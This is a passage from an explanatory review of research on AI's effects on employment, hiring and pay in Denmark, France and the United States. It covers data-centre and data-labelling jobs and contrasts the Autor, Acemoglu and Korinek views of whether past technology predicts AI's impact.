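|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 100 | 125 | 105 | 16% |
| Non-adopter | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5% |

The gap is 11 percentage points, although the adopter gained five workers and the other firm lost five.

The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 per cent below trend. Larger adopters kept their total employment on trend but shifted some of it from exposed occupations to others. Firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing more, and the number of staff with less than two years' service fell by roughly a quarter relative to trend. In exposed occupations, adopters' employment was 25 per cent below trend, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. The shortfall was also larger among young university graduates.

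These details fit an effect of AI well, because a general slump at the adopting firms would probably have affected occupations more evenly. But the size of the estimate depends on extending a two-year trend for another three years. Firms were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021–22, and those that grew fastest would probably have slowed anyway. If those firms were also more likely to adopt AI, the method would attribute some of that slowdown to AI. Adopters and non-adopters followed their trends about equally closely before 2023, but this is weak evidence for the method because the economists fitted the trends to those years.

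The estimate has also varied between versions. In the June 2026 slides for *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) put the gap after two years at about 8 per cent, or 14 per cent when they reweighted non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely. The September paper puts it at 6 per cent. Every version shows adopters falling behind, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI and limit hiring as parts of the same plan.

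Total Danish employment shows no clear effect from AI. Small firms that adopted AI early employ too few people to change the national total noticeably. For example, if such firms had 4 per cent of a country's workers and employed 15 per cent fewer people than they otherwise would have, national employment would be only 0.6 per cent lower, even if nobody found work elsewhere. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, suggests in Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) that many people who might have joined the adopting firms found jobs at others.

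AI's effect on employment and hiring could become easier to see as more firms adopt the technology. The share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts it at 59 per cent. But early adopters may differ from later ones.

The Danish data also show how much the choice of comparison matters. Industries with more AI exposure did lose employment relative to others, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that difference to firms that adopted AI. The rest arose because exposed industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used it. A study that compared industries by exposure alone could therefore have blamed AI for about four times as much. (This assumes that AI did not harm the firms without it. Among French manufacturers, competitors of firms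 that installed robots did lose jobs.)

### Why another Danish study found no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) also studied Denmark, but found no measurable effect of AI on employment. They surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks, accountants and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that did not.

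Total hours changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 2 per cent. Hiring, departures and the share of young workers didn't differ either. Young people's employment did fall in several of these occupations, as in America, but not because of the workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated the most that adoption could explain. About 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the largest fall in the young workers' share consistent with the data was 0.33 percentage points at each:

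0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption could account for less than a quarter of it. They suggest that the wider economy caused the rest, or that firms froze hiring in anticipation of AI they had not yet adopted.

The end date explains part of the difference from the central bank's results, because the central bank's gap nearly doubled during 2025. It can't explain all of the difference, because the central bank had already found a gap of about 6 per cent after two years, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a gap above 2 per cent at that point.

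The two studies also define adoption differently. The central bank looked at firms that had used AI since 2023, while Humlum and Vestergaard counted any workplace that encouraged chatbots by late 2024, including some that may only just have started. In their comparison group, where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had still used them at work and 7 per cent did so daily. Including recent adopters and comparing them with workers who also used AI would both make an effect harder to detect.

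Firm size may also explain some of the disagreement. If AI reduced employment by 8 per cent at small firms but not at large ones, and large firms had three-quarters of the workers, the average effect would be only 2 per cent. Both studies could then be right, because early adoption could have slowed hiring at small firms while the typical workplace that encouraged chatbots changed little. But the central bank found the largest shortfall in exposed occupations, the ones Humlum and Vestergaard studied, so the disagreement about 2024 remains partly unexplained.

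SIEPR cites a study using American data in which firms that bought AI tools increased employment by 10 per cent over the next two years, with most of the growth at the firms that spent the most per employee. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to buy AI tools, as with computers and robots.

### Permanent jobs for young people in France

French evidence on hiring resembles the American findings. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that since late 2022 employers had cut permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 more in occupations where AI could do or assist with most tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the shortfall as 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring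 for office jobs. It also notes that the jobs easiest to automate are often the easiest to do from home, so it is as hard in France as in America to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

The 75,000 contracts are not 75,000 lost jobs, because fewer people also left their jobs. If a firm of 100 people normally replaces 20 leavers a year but one year has only 12 to replace, its hiring falls by 40 per cent and it still has 100 employees. Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026.

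Fewer departures benefit older workers who keep their jobs but don't help young people looking for their first job, who need vacancies. Some of the young people affected may have taken temporary contracts instead, which would leave total employment unchanged but make their work less stable.

### Pay, job security and the applicants employers turned away

Pay has hardly responded so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. A fall in hiring can raise average pay because the staff who remain are older and better paid, so they also looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits was not obviously related to exposure. The records leave out bonuses, shares and overtime, which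 make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed professions.

Neither Danish study found an effect on pay. The central bank found no change in wages at firms that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that people who used chatbots earned about the same as similar people who did not. Any average difference was below 2 per cent, even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Asked directly, 97.7 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

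Chatbot users who changed occupation had earnings growth 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes, and tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful. But most of those other Danes had not changed occupation, and people often switch because they have found better pay. The 12-point difference therefore does not measure the effect of AI, although AI may have helped some of the users qualify for their new work.

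Stable pay could mean that employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its salary. It also doesn't show what happened to people who weren't hired. For example, a graduate who would have earned $60,000 as an analyst might take a $35,000 job in a shop. She would earn $25,000 less, even though average pay in both jobs stayed the same.

People who already have jobs have not become noticeably less secure in them. Departures fell in both the American and French data, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no loss of hours among people who were at chatbot-adopting workplaces before the technology arrived, whether or not they stayed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Californian unemployment claims that layoffs were higher among university-educated workers in exposed jobs.

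Companies' own explanations of layoffs are a poor guide to how often AI is the cause because, as Brookings points out, a chief executive would rather credit AI for job cuts than admit to having hired too many people. According to SIEPR, only 5 per cent of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many of those reported gains as losses. Most firms had little reason to report an effect because they did not use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 18 per cent of American firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used it in any part of their business around the end of 2025.

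Low departure rates, like long job tenure, may only mean that few employers are hiring. None of these studies has yet measured how long jobs started since 2022 last, or whether more of them are temporary.

The largest gap in the evidence is on young people whom employers didn't hire. Studies of displaced workers cover people who lost a job, but a 23-year-old who never got one appears in no firm's records. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, so some are struggling. Others may have found comparable work at a hospital or a new business outside the ADP sample. To learn how many did, researchers would have to follow whole graduating classes through tax or social security records, and compare the careers of those who graduated before and after 2022.

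## New jobs created by AI and what the earlier record predicts

Payroll and hiring data show where employers took on fewer people after ChatGPT appeared, but not how many jobs AI added elsewhere. Estimates of that number depend heavily on what counts as an AI job. Economists who agree about the history of computers still disagree about how far it helps predict whether AI will lead to enough new jobs.

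### A million jobs gained and 200,000 lost

In September 2026 The Economist estimated that AI had created around a million jobs in the United States, compared with roughly 200,000 lay-offs since mid-2023 that it counted as due to AI. Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) quotes the article at length, and Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs* (2026) gives more of its figures. Two of them add up to about a million:

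| Group | Jobs above trend | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists | 730,000 | 2022 |
| Five industries linked to data centres | 320,000 | 2023 |
| Total | 1,050,000 | |

Some people may be counted in both rows, because one row counts workers by occupation and the other by industry. An electrical engineer at a firm that makes transformers could appear in both.

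The totals also depend on the growth trend before 2022. Suppose an occupation had 1 million workers in 2022 and has 1.2 million in 2026. If it had been growing by 2 per cent a year, it would have reached about 1.08 million on trend, which leaves 118,000 extra jobs. At 4 per cent a year, it would have reached 1.17 million, which leaves only 30,000. The totals also include any extra jobs created after 2022 by something other than AI, such as upgrades to the electricity grid.

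The comparison with lay-offs is lopsided because The Economist counted all employment above trend as a gain, but the 200,000 covers only lay-offs linked to AI. It leaves out jobs that disappear when, for example, a bank stops replacing clerks who leave. The article reports that since January 2023 employment has fallen by roughly 10 per cent among customer-service workers and 15 per cent among administrative assistants. The United States had nearly 3 million customer-service representatives, so a 10 per cent fall in that group alone is close to 300,000 jobs. AI did not cause all of those losses, since companies also move call centres abroad, or all of the gains. The Economist thinks the new jobs more than offset weaker hiring in back offices, which may be right, but the margin would be much smaller than five to one.

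Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, also arrives at about a million AI jobs. He estimates that they make up roughly 1 per cent of professional jobs, though 1 per cent of America's roughly 70 million managers and professionals would be only 700,000. According to *One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse* (Bolt, 2026), LinkedIn counted 640,000 AI-specific jobs created between 2023 and 2025. These figures can overstate job creation, because when a company renames a statistician "AI scientist", the number of AI jobs rises by one but total employment stays the same.

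The Economist also cited the 162,000 jobs that American employers added in August, but employers added only 29,000 in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Neither figure is strong evidence of AI's effect on employment.

### How long data-centre jobs last

Most of the work a data centre creates comes before it opens. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated in 2017 that a typical large data centre employs 1,688 local workers during construction and supports 157 local jobs once open. Employment therefore depends mainly on how many centres are under construction rather than how many exist. The next table is an invented example in which each centre takes 1,000 people a year to build and 100 to run.

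| | Centres being built | Construction jobs | Centres running | Operating jobs | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth year of a boom | 100 | 100,000 | 400 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Sixth year, when building slows | 40 | 40,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 90,000 |

More than a third of the jobs disappear in a year, even though there are more data centres than ever.

There was little sign of such a slowdown in late 2026. Spending on data-centre construction was running at more than $75 billion a year, up nearly 60 per cent from a year earlier. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, found that four industries tied to data centres, utilities and related infrastructure accounted for essentially all the net job growth in American construction and manufacturing that year. He expects this to continue in 2027 but warns that it makes the economy more dependent on AI investment.

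The jobs pay well while they last. According to the job site Indeed, advertised pay for installation and maintenance jobs at data centres is about 40 per cent higher than for comparable work elsewhere. In the year to June, average hourly earnings rose by more than 13 per cent in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8 per cent among electrical contractors. Electricians can also take their skills to another site when a project ends. But an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so the trade is hard to enter for a 50-year-old who has just lost a call-centre job.

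### From AI engineers to data labellers

The office jobs that AI has added range from some of the best paid in the economy to some of the worst. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, found in its *Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2025) that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56 per cent more than others in the same occupation. That is far more than the premium of about 1.8 per cent that Autor and colleagues found for new job titles in general. Part of the gap probably arises because employers mostly ask for AI skills when hiring senior specialists. If AI skills follow the pattern of earlier new work, the premium will shrink as more people learn them.

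Data labellers write, grade and correct the examples that AI models learn from. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, surveyed data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The workers' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A union's survey may attract people with complaints, but this median is well below the pay of most of the clerical jobs that software replaced.

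Some labelling is much better paid. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, has said it pays them an average of $85 an hour. But this is mostly freelance work on projects that can end at short notice. Someone who gets ten hours a week for 30 weeks of the year earns $25,500 at that rate.

### What workers and employers report

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. He described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), which first appeared in The Conversation.

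| Since 2023, have you… | Yes |
|---|---|
| lost a job due to AI? | about 3% |
| landed a job that did not exist before AI? | about 6% |
| had a promotion or advancement related to AI? | about 9% |

The survey included only people with jobs, so it undercounts those who lost one to AI and doesn't establish that AI created twice as many jobs as it destroyed. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 workers lose their jobs to AI, and 25 of them find other work while 15 don't. A survey of the 985 people still employed would find that 2.5 per cent had lost a job to AI, when the true figure is 4 per cent. It would not undercount people who gained a job in the same way, unless they had since lost it.

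The percentages also imply implausible totals. With about 163 million Americans employed, 6 per cent is nearly 10 million people in jobs that did not exist before AI, or ten times The Economist's estimate. The 3 per cent who lost a job come to about 5 million, or 25 times the lay-offs it counted. Some respondents may have counted any new job that involves AI, and Dixon acknowledges that workers find it hard to know whether AI caused a change in their job. If two in a hundred respondents misread the question about job loss or wrongly blamed AI, most of the 3 per cent would be error. The survey is better evidence that most workers have noticed no effect on their jobs than of how gains compare with losses. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) notes that Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised by the result.

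Few employers report an effect on employment either, and the share has not grown. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 4.3 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had raised or lowered their employment over the previous six months, compared with 5.4 per cent two years earlier. Over that time the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 5 to 18 per cent, partly because the survey question was broadened.

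In the same survey, 10 per cent of firms that use AI said it had performed a task that an employee used to do, and 11 per cent said it had introduced a task that nobody had been doing, according to Noahpinion, a blog by the economist Noah Smith. Smith takes this as a sign that new tasks are probably keeping up with lost ones. But the survey counts firms rather than hours of work, so a firm that automates half its accounts office and adds one weekly check of the software would report one of each. The answers also don't show whether a person or the AI does the new task.

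In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) looked for the same changes in Europe, using a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them interviewed in the first half of 2024. About 12 per cent had used generative AI for their job, and national shares ranged from under 3 per cent to around a quarter. Workers also reported whether new technology had removed any of their tasks or added new ones. People whose jobs are already changing may be more likely to take up AI, so Henseke compared workers in similar occupations in countries where those occupations had adopted AI to different extents. He detected no effect of AI on tasks removed or created.

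A small effect would have been hard to find so early. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8 per cent of people who used chatbots at work had gained new tasks from them. The share was 17 per cent where employers actively promoted chatbots. If 12 per cent of European workers used AI and 8 per cent of those gained new tasks, only about 1 per cent of all workers would have gained them. The interviews also took place before most of the recent improvement in AI models.

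### Gains and losses that cancel out

An average effect of zero can mean that nothing happened, or that some people gained about as much as others lost. For example, if half of an insurer's staff lose $4,000 a year and the other half gain $4,000, a study of average pay would find no effect.

Freund and Mann (2025) show how this could happen within a single occupation. In their model, each job combines several tasks, and workers differ in which tasks they do best. When language models take over information processing, workers who specialise in it leave the occupation and lose pay. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more, because those tasks become a larger part of the job. These results are simulated, but they show why an occupation's exposure score is a poor guide to what will happen to any one person in it.

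Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* found a small positive link between AI exposure and hourly wages. It suggests that the link may be small because larger, opposing effects of automation and augmentation partly cancel out.

Economists at the investment firm Apollo found that since 2023, real wages in the American occupations most exposed to AI have grown 6.7 percentage points more slowly than in less exposed ones, with no significant difference in employment (凤凰网, *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a CNBC report). The estimate rests on only 11 highly exposed occupations. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute adds that the gap could partly reflect rising pay in other jobs. If AI makes software cheaper and firms spend the savings on other kinds of work, pay for that work rises, and programmers fall behind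 even if their own pay isn't cut. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay.

### Two centuries of patents

Because AI's record is so short, several economists have looked to earlier technologies for guidance. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) go back furthest, to 1850, in *Technology and Labor Markets*. They used a language model with web search to describe the tasks of every occupation in the US census for each decade from 1850 to 2010. They then compared those descriptions with the text of patents from the same period, and counted a task as exposed if its wording closely matched that of patents for new inventions.

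Each occupation has a score for mean exposure, which is the average exposure of its tasks, and one for concentration, which is how far that exposure falls on just a few of them. Suppose a claims handler spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks. If software can do a fifth of the work in every task, it competes with her in all of them. If it can do all of one task and none of the others, her mean exposure is the same, but she can move those eight hours to the other four tasks, which still need a person. She then spends 40 hours on them instead of 32 and gets a quarter more of that work done.

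The historical evidence fits this reasoning. Occupations with higher mean exposure later grew more slowly or shrank, but among occupations with the same mean exposure, those with more concentrated exposure did better. Industries with more relevant patents also employed more people across all their occupations. Like Autor and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used breakthrough patents to test whether technology was the cause.

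The effect also depended on the kind of task:

| Tasks exposed to new technology | Employment before the 1960s | Employment since the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Fell | Fell |
| Cognitive | Rose | Fell |
| Dealing with people | No clear link | No clear link |

Until computers arrived, inventions mostly helped people who worked with information and replaced people who worked with their hands. Over the twentieth century, technology therefore shifted demand towards occupations that were better paid, required more education and employed more women.

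Liu and colleagues expect AI to reverse part of this shift. If it replaces cognitive work as earlier machines replaced manual work, demand should move towards occupations with lower pay, less educated workers and more men. The forecast is only about relative demand, so it would be correct even if office jobs fell by 10 per cent and building jobs by 2 per cent. It also gives little reason to expect a return of well-paid middle-level jobs.

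### Does experience protect workers from AI?

The forecast assumes that AI will mainly automate cognitive tasks that require little prior experience. This fits the payroll data so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in occupations exposed to AI fell among young workers but held up among experienced ones.

It fits less well with what AI models can now do, which includes work that people need many years of training to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks on which the best models matched or outperformed up to 47 per cent of industry professionals. By late 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

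*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures exposure by which tasks a model could learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Average exposure was 37.0 in entry-level jobs, 42.9 in mid-level jobs and 34.2 among executives. By this measure, a few years' experience does not make workers less exposed, though executives are somewhat less exposed. The differences are modest, and exposure measures what a model could learn rather than what employers use it for.

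If AI can also do work that requires long experience, the direction of Liu and colleagues' forecast probably still holds, because highly paid professionals would lose even more of their advantage. But the effect of having exposure concentrated in one task could change. A lawyer benefits when software does her document searches and she keeps the advice and negotiation. If the software can later draft the advice too, her exposure is no longer concentrated, and her occupation becomes more like the claims handler's, where software competes with the worker in every task. The forecast would be less certain if AI also made robots much better, because manual work would then be exposed too.

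Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated* describes research by Albanesi and co-authors on AI in Europe before generative AI. They found that exposure to AI was associated with employment growth in most countries, but not with the squeeze on middle-skilled workers that computers had brought. Total employment may therefore hold up again, even if different workers lose out.

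### Why the earlier record might still apply

One reason to expect enough new jobs is that if AI makes legal advice or software cheaper, people may buy much more of it, as happened with banking when cash machines made branches cheaper to run. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) offers some support, using data from more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent over the next two years, slightly more than their staff as a whole. Light users of AI saw no significant change. Kharazian works for Ramp, whose payment records supplied the data, and he notes that the adopters were already growing faster than other firms, so AI may not have caused the extra hiring.

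In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), David Autor suggests that AI could let people with some training do work that only doctors, lawyers and other highly trained professionals do now. His example is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with extra training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, partly with the help of electronic records and other information technology. If AI spreads expertise in this way, people with some training would have more well-paid work, and professionals might lose some of their pay advantage.

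Autor says AI could do this if people design and use it well, but he doesn't forecast that it will. The outcome also depends on how much training the work still requires. If AI diagnoses so reliably that anyone could read out the answer, a nurse's training is worth less, and the job may change as the inventory clerk's did.

### Why it might not

Daron Acemoglu accepts that new tasks rescued workers in the past, but not that they always will. His work with Restrepo found that the reinstatement effect had already weakened after 1987, well before generative AI. He also doubts that AI will raise output enough to create much demand elsewhere. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years by the average saving in cost:

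Productivity gain = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

A gain of 0.66 per cent over a decade is tiny, and AI that adds so little could replace many workers while making few things cheaper. But the estimates of the share of tasks AI takes over and how much it cuts their cost both come from evidence on much weaker models than those of late 2026. If AI took over 15 per cent of tasks and cut their cost by 30 per cent, the same formula would give a gain of 4.5 per cent.

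Acemoglu told CNBC that there was no convincing evidence that AI had significantly changed pay in any industry or group, but that evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs was growing. He expects American workers to lose more through lower pay than through unemployment, because the country's labour market is flexible and its safety net is weak.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh consider the more radical possibility that AI will eventually be able to do everything people can. They rank human tasks from the simplest to the most complex and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can keep rising forever. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can be and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can start to fall before that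 if automation moves faster than businesses can build the equipment that makes the remaining workers productive.

The strongest reason to doubt that the earlier record predicts AI's effect on jobs is that AI may take on new tasks as well as existing ones. In the past, someone had to write a program before a computer could do a new task, so people had time to do it first and earn extra pay for it. A general-purpose AI model can often attempt a new task on the day the task appears. For example, data labelling was one of the first jobs that AI created on a large scale, but AI models now grade and correct other models' answers.

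Even if new tasks go to people, they may come too slowly. Henseke cites figures showing that the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 26 per cent in late 2024 to 43 per cent in early 2026. If 3 per cent of an occupation's workers retire each year, employers can shrink it by about a quarter over ten years without dismissing anyone. If they make the same reduction in three years, retirements account for only 9 percentage points, and the rest must come from workers who want to stay.

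### Telling the views apart

The table compares what one would expect to see in data that governments already collect if Autor's scenario happened and if Korinek's did. Neither says that his scenario will definitely happen.

| | Autor: AI spreads expertise | Acemoglu: AI replaces workers for small savings | Korinek: AI learns nearly every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Faster | Barely faster | Much faster |
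| Labour share | Stable or rising | Falling | Falling steeply |
| New work for people | Plenty, including for people without a degree | Too little to replace lost work | Brief, because AI soon does it too |
| Pay | Rises for middle-paid workers who take on expert tasks | Stagnates or falls in exposed groups | May rise at first, then falls widely |

The labour share in American businesses outside farming was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That fits poorly with Autor's hopeful case, but the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT. A further fall alone would not show whether Acemoglu or Korinek was closer, because it would be consistent with both, but productivity growth would help to distinguish them.

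Pay for new job titles could give a warning sooner. In the past, the pay premium for new work seems to have faded over decades as more people learned the skills. If titles that first appeared in 2025 lose their premium within two or three years, and employers have given the work to AI rather than to newly trained people, the earlier record would be a poor guide to the future.
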